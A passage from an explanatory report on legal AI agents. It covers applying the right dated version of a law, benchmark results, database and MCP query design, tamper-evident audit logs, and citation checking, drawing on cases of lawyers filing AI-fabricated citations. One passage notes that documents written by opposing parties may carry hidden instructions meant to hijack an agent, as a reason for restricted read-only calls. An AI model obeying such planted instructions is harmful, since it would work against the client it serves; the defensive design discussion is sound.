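| New law: Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24 / 0 / 5 | 63 / 17 / 56 | 87 / 51 / 70 | 83 / 50 / 71 |
| Old law, one provision: ChatGPT-5.2 | 50 / 12 / 35 | 47 / 26 / 45 | 73 / 45 / 56 | 73 / 48 / 48 |
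| Old law, one provision: Claude Opus 4.5 | 35 / 4 / 15 | 64 / 42 / 63 | 79 / 53 / 73 | 81 / 49 / 68 |
| Old law, one provision: DeepSeek V3.2 | 37 / 4 / 12 | 40 / 5 / 15 | 50 / 34 / 48 | 44 / 26 / 47 |
| Old law, several provisions: ChatGPT-5.2 | 43 / 5 / 18 | 39 / 8 / 31 | 57 / 18 / 40 | 62 / 29 / 50 |
| Old law, several provisions: Claude Opus 4.5 | 26 / 0 / 10 | 64 / 32 / 58 | 74 / 29 / 52 | 79 / 37 / 67 |
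| Old law, several provisions: DeepSeek V3.2 | 27 / 0 / 10 | 30 / 1 / 11 | 39 / 7 / 30 | 45 / 12 / 32 |

Dated texts improved the outcome score in every row. Without tools, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome on 40 percent of the new-law questions but never earned full marks for its reasoning. Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so the outcome score alone is not very informative. The setting without tools was also somewhat artificial, because the models were instructed to rely only on the legal texts provided, even though there were none, and to decline if they lacked information. Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined 22 of the 115 new-law questions, while ChatGPT-5.1 answered them all.

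Web search helped less, which the researchers attribute mainly to its preference for recent pages. A search for the rules on blood samples, for example, will mostly return pages about the current rules. On the old-law questions, models with web search scored about 0.2 points higher out of 1 when the facts dated from after October 2014 than when they were older. In the other settings, the difference was about 0.05 and not statistically significant.

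But a preference for recent pages should have helped on the new-law questions, where ChatGPT-5.1 still applied the right version only 17 percent of the time. Searching was optional, and the model may often have answered from its training data instead, though the study does not report how often it searched. Claude Opus 4.5 did much better with web search. On questions with several provisions, it applied the right versions 58 percent of the time with web search and 52 percent with the similarity search over dated texts. The advantage of a dated collection therefore depends on the model and on how the sections are selected.

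Even with dated texts, only about half of the new-law answers earned full marks for reasoning, partly because full marks are a strict standard. On the same questions, the average marks with dated texts were between 0.78 and 0.88 on all four criteria, so most answers were largely right. The models may also have lacked some of the text they needed. The filter ensures that a section has the right date, but not that it is the right section, and fewer than half of these answers earned full marks for citing the right provisions. In the tenancy case, a model given section 574b but not section 126b would have to remember what "text form" means.

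A model may still fail to use the right text when it has it. *BLT* (2023), an early test of basic legal tasks, gave models sections of the U.S. Code with a small but important change and asked them to repeat the text. Claude 2.1 returned the original wording in 17 of 1,000 cases. Newer models may do this less, but a reader who assumes that the model copied its source would have no reason to look for the error.

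### Deciding which date counts

The filter's result depends on the date it receives. This matters little in the tenancy case, because the notice and the objection both came in February 2025. If the landlord had given notice in December 2024 and the tenant had objected in January 2025, the question would contain two dates with different rules. The model answer in the Munich study is based on the date of the objection, but a program that searches for dates can't determine which one applies.

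Some rules also require more than one version of the law. A German criminal court must compare the rules in force when the defendant committed the offense with those in force at sentencing, and apply the more lenient ones. A filter that returns only one version would make this comparison impossible.

*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests this choice with 51,956 Chinese civil judgments. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021, but courts still apply the old ones to many earlier events. A court deciding a dispute in 2023 over a guarantee given in 2016, for example, may have to use the earlier law. The Code can also apply to earlier events in some cases, such as when it fills a gap or better protects the parties. The models received the facts and the plaintiff's claims and had to name the provisions that applied. The researchers compared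 these with the ones the court had cited. The score is the number of provisions the model got right, including the version, divided by the total number of different provisions named by the model, the court or both.

The study tested nine models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, three sizes of Qwen3, and LegalOne-8B, a small model trained on legal material. All nine scored above 70 percent when the new Code applied and below 25 percent when the old law did. Depending on the model, 69 to 94 percent of the errors came from applying the Code where the old law governed.

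The models had the relevant knowledge but tended not to use it when deciding a case. When shown a provision, they correctly identified whether it came from the Code or an older statute 88 to 100 percent of the time, and all of them answered more than 80 percent of questions about the transition rules correctly. A short reminder to consider when the events happened and whether the law applies retroactively raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the old-law cases from about 14 percent to about 50 percent. GPT-5.4 at its high-effort setting rose from 24 to 42 percent, and Claude Opus 4.6 from less than 3 percent to about 10 percent. Developers can easily add such a reminder, but it isn't enough on its own.

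This seems to conflict with the Munich study, which found little sign of a bias toward recent law outside web search, but the two studies measured different things. The Munich study compared older and newer superseded rules, while Huang and colleagues compared superseded rules with current ones. The Munich models also did poorly without tools whenever the answer depended on an old version. Replacing whole statutes with a single famous code may produce a stronger bias than ordinary amendments do, so the size of the effect in China may not generalize to other countries.

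*LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), another Chinese test, covers a wider range of tasks involving time. It has nine kinds of task, from recalling when a statute took effect to working out whether a claim had expired. The eight models tested were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1-8B, LegalOne-8B and DISC-LawLLM-7B. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest overall, with 84.57 out of 100, when it reasoned at length before answering.

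The best models were much better at working with the dates in a case than at naming the version of a statute in force on a given date. GPT-5.4 counted the days between two events and put events in order with about 98 percent accuracy, but the top score for naming the version was 60.62 percent. On average, in 85 percent of the errors on this task, the model named the right statute but gave the wrong version label or none. When GPT-5.4 made this kind of error, it usually left the label out, which is less serious than naming the wrong version. When it reasoned at length, it omitted fewer labels but invented more, and its accuracy fell slightly, from 59.96 to 58.63 percent.

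This weakness is easy to fix for an agent. The models had to answer from memory, but an agent can look up the answer in a database that stores the dates of each version. The failure that Huang and colleagues found is harder to fix, because somebody has to choose the date before the lookup can begin. Deadlines also require judgment about the facts. The best *LexKairos* score on whether a legal right had permanently lapsed was 77.22 percent, though this is a rough figure based on only 180 questions.

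### Training agents to search by date

A developer can also train an agent to include dates in its searches. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes LegalSearch-R1, an agent trained to do this and based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Its developers used reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that leads to successful answers. The agent could search the web and a database of all historical versions of 16 major Chinese statutes. Each article in the database has a start and end date, and the search tool removes articles that were not valid at the time in question.

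In one example, an inheritance dispute arose between 2001 and 2004 over whether a recorded will could override an earlier notarized one. The agent learned from the web that the 2021 Civil Code had ended the priority of notarized wills. It then queried the database, which returned the old Inheritance Law because of the dates, and the agent correctly concluded that the notarized will prevailed. The other systems applied the current Code and got the opposite result.

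The training led the agent to include a date in more queries, 502 on the main test compared with 97 to 227 for other search agents built on the same model. When asked to recite an article as it stood in a given year, it scored 96.73 out of 100 for matching the wording. DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model working from memory, scored 63.30.

That result mostly shows the value of the database, since no model can be expected to memorize every version of every article. On the other six tasks in the main test, LegalSearch-R1 averaged 49.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 48.4. That is a good result for a much smaller model, but having the right text did not make prison terms easier to predict (both models scored 13.28). The questions also stated the relevant year, so the agent did not have to work out which date applied.

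### When the database misses an amendment

Even a well-trained agent will retrieve old law if the database does not contain the latest amendment. Some developers add a second model to check whether the sources in an answer are still current. Shah and colleagues tested what such a checker does when its list of amendments is incomplete. They used 48 Internet technical standards that newer ones had replaced, because the publisher keeps an exact record of replacements. They gave each checker the title, date and summary of both the old and the new document, and asked it to review an answer that cited the old one.

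With a complete record, the checkers caught nearly every outdated citation, but so would a simple lookup. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed those 24 old documents as still in force:

| Checker | Caught from the documents alone | Caught with the faulty record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
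| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Every checker did worse with the faulty record than with no record. Changing "in force" to "no replacement recorded," which was true, did not help. A warning that the record might be incomplete restored most of the catches for every checker except Gemma, but it also brought back the false alarms that the record had prevented.

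Statutes are more complex than technical standards because an amendment may change only one sentence, so the numbers could be quite different for law. But legal databases have the same kind of gap, as the German data protection law shows. If a database gave the date of its last update with each answer, the agent would at least know which recent amendments it still needs to look for.

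## How an agent queries a legal database and what record it leaves

An agent can use only what its queries return. Even if a database holds every version of a statute with the correct dates, a poorly designed query can return half a provision or the wrong year's wording. The query's design also determines how much a lawyer can check afterward, since a list of similar passages is harder to retrace than a series of exact lookups.

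### What ordinary retrieval loses

Most RAG systems treat legal texts like any other documents. They cut the text into passages and convert each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then convert the question in the same way and retrieve the few passages whose embeddings are closest to it. In *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, de Martim argues that this method loses a provision's place in the statute, mixes its versions and hides the acts that gave it force.

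Suppose someone asks whether religious organizations in Brazil pay tax. The closest match in a similarity search may be a fragment of Article 150 of the constitution that lists "religious entities and temples of any cult" and their charities but does not mention taxes. The full rule spans three levels. The article's opening clause identifies the public bodies bound by the rule, item VI forbids them to tax certain groups, and sub-item (b) names religious entities as one of those groups. Standard similarity scores cannot represent this structure because they are the same in both directions, whereas the sub-item depends on the opening clause but not the reverse.

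A system that always returns whole articles keeps each item with its opening clause, but it can still miss a definition or exception in another article, as with the meaning of "text form" in the German tenancy case. Limiting the number of results can also leave out relevant text. If an article contains nine exemptions in separate passages and the system returns only the six closest matches, the model doesn't receive the other three or any indication that they exist. De Martim suggests testing for this by requesting every item under a provision and checking that the list is complete and in the right order.

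Mixing versions is the failure Prior and colleagues measured in Munich. When they removed the date filter from their system for some questions, its accuracy dropped substantially.

The last failure is that a similarity score measures only how well a passage matches a question, while a lawyer also needs to know which statute, amendment or ruling put the rule in place. For a question about Brazil's presumption of innocence, an ordinary system may return the constitutional text with several Supreme Court rulings ranked by their resemblance to the question. The 2016 ruling could appear above the 2019 ruling that reversed it. Storing dates and amendment numbers in the database does not help if the system drops them before the passage reaches the model.

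Developers can fix some of these weaknesses in the default design with ordinary tools. The Munich system, for example, loaded full sections and filtered them by date, but it did not trace which act had produced each version. Doing so requires a database that stores amendments as separate records.

### The CourtListener connection

A developer can let the agent query a legal database directly instead of preparing its own index. The CourtListener connection that the Free Law Project launched in May 2026 works this way. An MCP server gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it accepts. The model selects a tool and fills in the inputs. The server runs the request and returns the data, and the model then selects its next step.

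According to O'Diah, an agent can use the connection to reach millions of federal and state court decisions, the citations between them, recordings of oral arguments, and judges' financial disclosures. It can also search a large collection of documents from PACER, the federal courts' electronic filing system. The most heavily used functions, including search, citation checks and alerts about new filings, have their own tools.

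For everything else, the agent uses two general tools. `get_endpoint_schema` returns the filters that a given part of the database accepts, and `call_endpoint` runs a query there. An agent checking whether a judge owned shares in one of the parties would look up the filters for financial disclosures, then send a query about that judge. The developers chose this design because describing a separate tool for every part of the database would take up too much of the model's context, the limited amount of text it can consider at once.

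Users sign in with a CourtListener account, which includes free access. According to the Free Law Project's help page, which has instructions for Claude and ChatGPT, the server also works with any other AI tool that supports MCP.

O'Diah describes the connection as infrastructure and says it is most useful to people who already know how to work with legal data. Court files contain addresses, financial details and medical histories, so users need to be careful about what they retrieve. The listed contents are court materials rather than statutes, so an agent researching the refrigerated trailers could find Virginia decisions on leases there but would need another source for the leasing statute. Until the planned citator is ready, an agent can list the later decisions that cite a case but has to read them to find out whether any overruled it.

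With the general tools, the model also has to write its own query. Looking up the available filters helps it avoid using one that doesn't exist, but it can still omit the court or date filter. The server would then return a valid list of decisions, some of them from the wrong state.

### An interface with fixed lookups

De Martim (2025), in *Deterministic Legal Agents*, proposes a stricter interface to a database of linked records rather than separate passages, using Brazilian law as the example. Each provision has a permanent record, called an item. Each dated state of the provision is a version, with its wording attached. An enactment, amendment or repeal is an action, linked to the versions it created or ended.

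The agent queries the database by choosing from a fixed set of read-only calls, each with defined inputs, and cannot write its own queries. De Martim's main reason is that a model writing its own query may omit the date condition and get a result that looks normal but belongs to the wrong period. Restricting the calls also limits the damage if a document contains hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent. That is a realistic concern in litigation, where the opposing side writes many of the documents an agent reads.

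The language model may guess at three points: when it interprets the question and plans its calls, when it searches for a provision to start from, and when it writes the answer. Every lookup in between returns the same result for the same identifier, dates and database state. De Martim calls this separation "Probability Isolation." It does not prevent errors, but it makes them easier to locate, because a reviewer can inspect the plan, the choice of starting point and the final wording separately, knowing that the lookups involved no guessing.

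### The auditor's liability, call by call

One of the Munich questions shows how this would work. A large German company, G-GmbH, hires an auditor to examine its annual accounts. The auditor negligently overlooks serious irregularities and, on March 10, 2020, issues an opinion approving the accounts without reservation. The company loses EUR 1.2 million as a result. Can it recover the full amount from the auditor?

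At the time, Section 323 of Germany's Commercial Code capped an auditor's liability for negligence at EUR 1 million. A later amendment raised the cap to EUR 1.5 million for companies like this one, so an agent that applied the current law would wrongly conclude that the company could recover everything.

The sequence below is hypothetical because de Martim's examples use Brazil's constitution and Germany has no official database of dated versions of its laws where the sequence could be run.

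| Call | What the agent sends | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| `searchTextUnits` | "Limit on an auditor's liability for negligence," March 10, 2020 | Passages ranked by score, with one from section 323 at the top |
| `resolveItemReference` | "Section 323(2) of the Commercial Code," March 10, 2020 | Possible matches with confidence scores, each with a permanent identifier |
| `getValidVersions` | The chosen identifier, March 10, 2020 | The version in force that day, its start and end dates, and links to the acts that created and ended it |
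| `getVersionTextUnits` | The identifier of that version, with a request for the official German wording | The text with the cap of EUR 1 million |
| `getItemAncestors` | The identifier of the provision | The section, the larger divisions of the code and the code itself |
| `getActionById` | The identifier of the act that ended the version | The amendment that raised the cap |

The first two calls involve a search, so the agent may pick the wrong result. The other four are fixed lookups. From their results, the model writes that the company can recover EUR 1 million and must bear the remaining EUR 200,000.

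For a complete answer, the agent also has to confirm that the law required an audit and that the auditor breached a duty, which involves three other sections of the code. It can find some of these with `getRelations`, which follows the cross-references recorded in the database. The old section 323 also set a higher limit for audits of listed stock corporations, so the agent has to confirm with the client that G-GmbH was not one, since no legal database can supply that information.

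The date is the weak point in this sequence because `getValidVersions` uses the current date if the call omits one. An agent that left the date out would receive the cap of EUR 1.5 million and advise the company to claim the full loss, even though the call was valid and the lookup worked as designed. De Martim suggests that software could reject plans that omit a necessary date. Developers should treat this check as essential because the mistake is easy to make.

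The same call accepts a second date, `observerTime`, which corresponds to the recording date in a bitemporal database. A reviewer in 2027 could use it to see what the database contained when the agent gave its advice.

Fixed lookups can also answer questions that a text search handles badly. For example, a user may ask for every provision that Brazil's Constitutional Amendment 26 changed. A search for the amendment's name will probably find the amendment itself, but the provisions it changed may not mention it. `getActionsBySource` follows the recorded links from the amendment to each version it created or ended. The agent could then compare Article 6 before and after the amendment and find that the only change was to add "a moradia" (housing) to the list of social rights.

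### Where the design can still fail

De Martim's paper specifies the calls and works through examples, but it does not measure whether agents using them answer more questions correctly than agents with ordinary RAG. The Munich study gives the design some indirect support, since filtering by date improved the results there. But its models did not have to plan a series of calls, which is the part of de Martim's design that depends most on the model's skill.

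Fixed lookups also reproduce any mistake in the database. If nobody had entered the amendment to section 323, an agent asked about a 2025 audit would report a cap of EUR 1 million every time. The design therefore shifts much of the work of ensuring accuracy from the agent to the people who maintain the database.

An error at the start is just as damaging. If the agent began with the Civil Code's general rule on damages for breach of duty, which has no such cap, it would still tell the company to claim EUR 1.2 million, even if every later lookup were accurate. The confidence scores are meant to catch some of these errors by letting the agent ask the user for clarification when the best score is low. However, they measure how well a reference matches a provision, so an agent that asked for the wrong section by its exact name would get a high score.

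Sometimes the database returns more than one valid version, such as the text of a provision and a binding interpretation that changes its effect. The agent must then decide which one controls the answer. De Martim acknowledges these limits and uses "trustworthy" only to mean that others can inspect, reproduce and contest the evidence behind an answer. An agent can meet this definition and still be wrong about the law, but a lawyer who reviews its work has a much better chance of finding out why.

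### What a stranger needs to repeat the search

Suppose G-GmbH disputes the advice a year later and hires another lawyer to examine it. A copy of the question and answer would not be enough, because an ordinary RAG system may by then return different documents for the same question.

In *ContextNest*, Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026) tested whether repeating a query returns the same documents, using 50 queries on a collection of 1,060 artificial documents. A search by embeddings, using an approximate index of the kind common in commercial systems, gave varying results for 80 percent of the queries. The average overlap was 0.611, where 1 means identical sets and 0 means no documents in common. Two lists of ten documents with that overlap would share seven or eight. In the worst case the overlap was 0.210, or three to four shared documents. An ordinary keyword search returned the same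 documents every time, so repeatable retrieval does not require a new kind of database.

De Martim's interface allows software to log the inputs, outputs and time of every call, along with any confidence scores. To repeat the search a year later, the new lawyer would also need to know the state of the database and how the agent used the results. A sufficient record would contain the following:

| Field | Entry in the auditor example | Purpose |
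|---|---|---|
| Question and facts | Can G-GmbH recover EUR 1.2 million? | To judge whether the agent researched the right issue |
| Legal date | March 10, 2020, when the auditor issued the opinion | To check the choice of version |
| Model | Name, version, instructions and settings | To identify the system that planned the search |
| Database | Name, address and level of access | To query the same source |
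| State of the database | Date of the last update or number of the snapshot | To exclude later additions and corrections |
| Calls | Every call in order, with its time and exact inputs | To run the search again |
| Results | All candidates and scores, including rejected ones, empty results and errors | To see what the agent overlooked |
| Texts used | Identifier, dates of validity and hash of each text | To confirm that the wording is the same |
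| Support | The provision behind each statement in the answer | To check the answer against its sources |
| Human changes | Who reviewed the answer and what they edited | To separate the agent's errors from later ones |

The log must record the inputs to each call, including any values the software filled in by default. If it omits a default date, a lawyer who repeats the call in 2027 will get the law as of 2027. The log should also include empty results, because a search for later amendments that found nothing is evidence that the agent at least looked for them.

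A hash confirms that two texts are identical, but nobody can reconstruct a text from it, so the firm should keep a copy of what the agent received unless the database preserves its old versions. Keeping a copy is especially important with a growing collection such as CourtListener, where the same search may return more cases next year. With the original list of results, the new lawyer can retrieve the same decisions and see which ones the agent could not have found.

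The record makes the search repeatable but not the model's choices, because the same model might plan different calls on a second attempt, and its developer may have withdrawn it by then. The new lawyer can avoid this problem by running the recorded calls directly, without a language model. A record this detailed also contains much of what the client told the firm, which raises the question of whether legal privilege protects it.

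### Making changes to the log visible

A firm facing a negligence claim might be tempted to edit its log. If the agent had left the date out of its call, for example, someone could add "March 10, 2020" to the log and blame the database for the error.

Sulpovar and colleagues' system, ContextNest, uses chains of hashes, as Git does, to reveal such changes in the documents an agent consults. Each hash covers the content, author, time and number of a version, and checkpoints do the same for the whole collection. Whenever an agent reads a document, the software records the version and the current checkpoint.

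Sulpovar and colleagues give the example of an agent that approves a supplier under a company's risk policy. Six months later, an auditor notices that the company had replaced that policy before the agent made its decision. The search index contained both versions, and nobody had recorded which one the agent read. A law firm could have the same problem with its standard contract clauses. With ContextNest, an agent can read only versions that the organization has approved and published, and the record shows which one it used.

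A firm could chain the entries in an agent's log in the same way, so that later adding a date to the third call would break the link to the fourth. A firm that controls the log could still rewrite the whole chain. To guard against this, it could send the client the latest hash along with the advice. The client would learn nothing about the log's contents from the hash but could later use it to prove that someone had changed the log.

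This method detects tampering but does not prevent it, and it cannot detect a call that was never logged. The evidence that ContextNest improves answers is also thin. In a 30-question test that its own developers designed to expose outdated documents, 97 percent of its answers passed, compared with 90 to 93 percent for keyword search, a difference of one or two questions. But it used only about a third as much input text, which would make an agent cheaper to run.

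### What a log would have revealed in the State Farm case

In 2026, lawyers defending the insurer State Farm in Los Angeles apologized for court filings that contained fabricated legal authority. Lawyers for the plaintiff, Fa'alagilagi Meni-Siliga, who had sued over the failed repair of her home after a fire, discovered the errors and raised them at a court conference on August 7.

CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* quotes the defense lawyers' explanations to the court. Jacquelene Robinson had used an AI tool called Irys to prepare the filings. She confirmed that eight of them contained seven citations to nonexistent cases, as well as incorrect case titles and quotations that did not appear in the cited cases. Robinson had believed that Irys "performed an internal cite check" and, wrongly, that it was tied to her firm's subscription to Westlaw,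 a major legal research service. The firm later filed corrected versions, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1658*.

A record like the one described above would have exposed the misunderstanding before the first filing. Its database field would have listed any sources Irys had searched, and Westlaw would not have been among them. The seven invented cases would have had no identifier or retrieved text, since no database could have supplied them. Robinson would also have found no entry for a check against Westlaw. This requires only a list of sources that the user can see, not hash chains or a specialized legal database.

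The log would have helped only if someone had looked at it. The lead trial lawyer, Kenneth Katel, told the court that he had not known AI had been used, so he had no reason to ask for a log. A safer design would put the essential information in the draft itself, for example by marking every citation whose source text the agent had not retrieved. Users should also be able to check a database connection before they start. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, they can check the CourtListener connection by typing `/mcp`.

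The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a mistake similar to Robinson's in the Cassata litigation, a malpractice case against an architectural firm over an alleged house collapse. A junior defense lawyer apparently used AI to research and write an argument without checking it, and then falsely denied using AI. Her supervisor believed that their firm had recently acquired a version of Westlaw with AI features. A list of sources could have corrected that belief, but the junior lawyer's denial is a reason to keep the log where the tool's user cannot edit or delete it.

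## How to check that a citation is real, current and supports the claim

Robinson trusted Irys because she believed it had done a "cite check," but that term covers several checks. A brief can cite a real case and still misquote it, omit a later ruling that overturned it, or rely on it for something the court never decided. Software can detect some of these errors with a simple lookup, but others require someone to read the case and understand the dispute.

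### Five checks, from lookup to legal judgment

An American case citation contains several facts that a reader can check. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993). The decision starts on page 762 of volume 997 of the Federal Reporter's second series, and the cited passage is on page 767. The parentheses identify the court as the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit and the year as 1993.

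| Check | Method | What needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| The authority exists | Look up the volume and page and compare the case name | Very little, unless the database lacks the case |
| The quotation matches | Search the cited page for the quoted words | Whether an edit changed the meaning |
| It is still good law | Consult a citator and read the later decisions | Which parts of the case a later court rejected |
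| It supports the claim | Read the opinion | Almost everything |
| It binds this court | Compare the two courts and the law they apply | Whether the passage was necessary to the decision |

The existence check has to cover the name as well as the number. One AI-generated citation placed *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* at 995 F.2d 348. There is a case on that page, but it is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

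Comparing quotations with their sources is also mostly mechanical, although lawyers may alter a quotation if they mark the change with brackets or ellipses. A program has to allow for these marks and still catch real errors. People misquoted opinions long before chatbots, as in one older brief that misquotes the phrase "so abstract and sweeping" as "so theoretical and broad."

*Roe v. Wade* passes both of these checks. A search for its citation, 410 U.S. 113, finds the case, and a lawyer can quote it accurately. But the Supreme Court overruled it in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* in 2022, so a lawyer who cites it today for a federal constitutional right to abortion misstates the law. The lawyer could still properly cite *Roe* to describe how the law developed, so software shouldn't reject a case just because it has been overruled.

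Checking whether a decision binds a court is partly a lookup, because a database can store which courts must follow which others. However, only the reasoning a court needed to reach its result is binding, not its passing remarks or a dissent. This check can therefore require the same close reading as checking whether the decision supports the claim.

### How a citator works and where it errs

The publisher of a citator processes each new decision in roughly the following way:

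1. Software finds every citation in the decision and identifies the earlier cases.
2. An editor or a program reads the text around each citation and classifies the treatment, for example as following, distinguishing, criticizing or overruling the earlier case.
3. The publisher adds that label to the earlier case's entry.
4. If the treatment is negative, the earlier case gets a warning, usually a colored flag whose color depends on how serious the treatment is.

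Two commercial citators, Shepard's and KeyCite, have long dominated the American market, according to LawNext's *New citators from vLex and Paxton* (2024). LexisNexis (2024), which owns Shepard's, describes a 29-step process carried out by attorney-editors. Cheaper services depend more on algorithms. Dewey B Strategic, a law librarian's blog, mentions Fastcase's Bad Law Bot as an early example. Such a program can look for phrases like "overruled by" next to a citation, which works well when a court uses them.

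Even established citators often disagree. LLRX's *Is it a “Good” Case?* (2019) describes a study by Paul Hellyer of 357 pairs of decisions in which at least one of three citators had labeled the later decision's treatment of the earlier one negative. All three agreed on only 53 pairs, or 15 percent. Hellyer judged that Shepard's and KeyCite each missed or mislabeled about a third of the negative treatments, and Bloomberg Law's BCite more than two-thirds. These are not error rates for citators in general, because the sample excludes the many decisions that all three treated as harmless and any negative treatment that all three missed. The products may have improved since, but the study is a good reason not to treat a clean result as proof that a case is still good law.

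Some of the difficulty lies in the classification. LexisNexis reports that KeyCite seemed most prone to errors where evaluating a precedent required legal judgment. LexisNexis was comparing a rival's product with its own, but these are also the cases in which careful editors are most likely to disagree. Kirschenfeld found in *Yellow Flag Fever* that a citator with a fixed, ranked set of labels seemed only marginally more accurate in describing negative treatment.

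A flag can also mislead when the label behind it is correct. It appears on the whole case even if a later court rejected only one of three holdings. A case may also have no flag even though the precedent it relied on has been overruled, because no later court has mentioned the case. For example, many lower courts applied the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which *Dobbs* also overruled, but *Dobbs* did not list all of their rulings. In 2018, Westlaw added an "overruling risk" warning for cases that depend on discredited authority. An agent that reads only the flag's color will discard some good cases and trust some bad ones, so it should also retrieve the later decisions and read the relevant passages.

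### A correction that left the false law in place

A case can be real and still good law but irrelevant to the sentence that cites it. In January 2026, the plaintiffs in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, filed a brief that their lawyer had revised with an AI tool. Five days later, the defendants pointed out fabricated citations, quotations and statements of law in the brief. The plaintiffs' lawyer filed a corrected version the next day.

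In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), the judge found that the lawyer had "merely deleted quotation marks while preserving the fabricated legal synthesis." For example, the corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the principle that fiduciaries, people with a duty to act for others, almost always share the financial interests of the entities they serve. *Perconti* is a real case about using corporate funds for personal benefit, but it contains no such principle.

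Removing the quotation marks made the brief harder to check. Software could search *Perconti* for the quoted sentence and report it missing, but a paraphrase left no exact wording to match. A tool that presents a failed quotation as a formatting error encourages this kind of fix, so it should instead prompt the user to reread the case. The lawyer insisted to the court that the authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced," but *Perconti*, though real, did not support the argument it was cited for.

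Involving more people would not necessarily have helped. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had given the citation check to a junior attorney and a paralegal. He then filed the brief without checking the authorities himself, and the court fined him $2,500 for it. The judge had already seen this problem in *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock, Inc* (2025), where she noted that some of the authorities in a motion did not support the propositions they were cited for.

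### Does the authority license the claim?

Under the Delaware court's rules, a lawyer who presents a filing certifies that its legal contentions are "warranted by existing law." In *Position*, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) propose a similar standard for AI. They argue that researchers should treat legal hallucination as a failure of warrant, meaning the authority does not justify the claim, rather than as a false statement or a fake citation.

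Their definition relates a claim, an authority and a context, which includes the place, court, date and stage of the case. The authority warrants the claim if it exists, supports the claim, applies in that context, is current on that date and has the legal status stated in the answer. The test covers only consequential claims, meaning those that could change what the user does.

Suppose someone loses a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs on May 1, 2026, and asks an AI system whether they have 30 days to appeal. The system says yes and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, which does set a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases. But Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party, so the deadline is June 30. A person who read the wrong answer in mid-June might abandon an appeal they could still file.

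Simpler definitions of hallucination miss some of these errors:

| Answer | Is the source real? | Does the source contain the stated rule? | Does it warrant the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites an invented case | No | No | No |
| Cites *Perconti* on fiduciaries' interests | Yes | No | No |
| Cites *Casey* as current law in 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cites the 30-day rule against a federal agency | Yes | Yes | No |
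| Cites the 30-day rule against a private company | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A test of accuracy alone would catch the last two errors in the table, since both answers are false, but it would pass an answer that gave the correct 60 days and cited the 30-day rule. Citing the wrong rule matters in a brief, because the judge will look up the source, but it matters much less to a person who only needs the date. Accuracy is also a poor test for arguments, because a lawyer may ask a court to change the law. Taranukhin and Shwartz would accept such an argument, whether or not it wins, if it states the current law correctly and discloses contrary authority.

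The proposal's own trial gives it only modest support. The researchers, not an AI system, wrote three answers to each of six questions: one that recited a default rule, one that refused to help and one that carefully limited its claims. All 18 answers cited or referred to real, relevant sources, but five of the six default answers failed the warrant test. According to the published labels, the same five also lacked full support from their sources, so a strict support check would have caught them too. The trial shows that checking for a real and relevant source is not enough, but it does not show that the warrant test improves on a careful reading of the source.

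Another objection is the expert time needed for labeling, which Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate at 125 to 250 hours for a test of 250 questions. Experts will also disagree on unsettled points, so the proposal labels those points as unsettled and penalizes answers that present them as settled.

The proposal also stretches the word "hallucination" to include confident advice given without knowing an essential fact, such as which state a tenant lives in. That error is serious, but it needs a different remedy from inventing a case. The proposal recommends reporting each kind of failure separately, which avoids most of the confusion. For court filings, warrant is the right standard because lawyers already have to meet it. Counting invented citations is still useful because it takes little effort and others can easily reproduce the result.

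### A benchmark for citation checkers

To test how well AI performs these checks, Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite, a set of 1,300 short texts with 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 contain errors. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT, and inserted errors into half of them. The other 300 texts are language models' statements about what a case decided, which the researchers checked by hand.

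There are five kinds of error:

- a citation to a case that does not exist
- a case name that does not match the citation
- a wrong page number
- a quotation with one or two words replaced by synonyms
- a false account of what the court decided

The researchers tested the systems on 390 of the texts. Most systems ran as agents that could look up citations in CourtListener, search the web, open opinions and search within them, with a limit of 30 steps per text. Claude Code used its own software with similar tools. Precision is the share of a system's warnings that were correct, and recall is the share of the errors it found. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low.

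| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 76.1% | 62.8% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5 agent | 40.8% | 84.4% | 55.0% |
| GPT-5 without tools | 36.9% | 58.2% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B agent | 28.9% | 65.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B agent | 21.1% | 55.1% | 30.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash agent | 16.9% | 66.9% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-8B agent | 12.0% | 41.1% | 18.6% |

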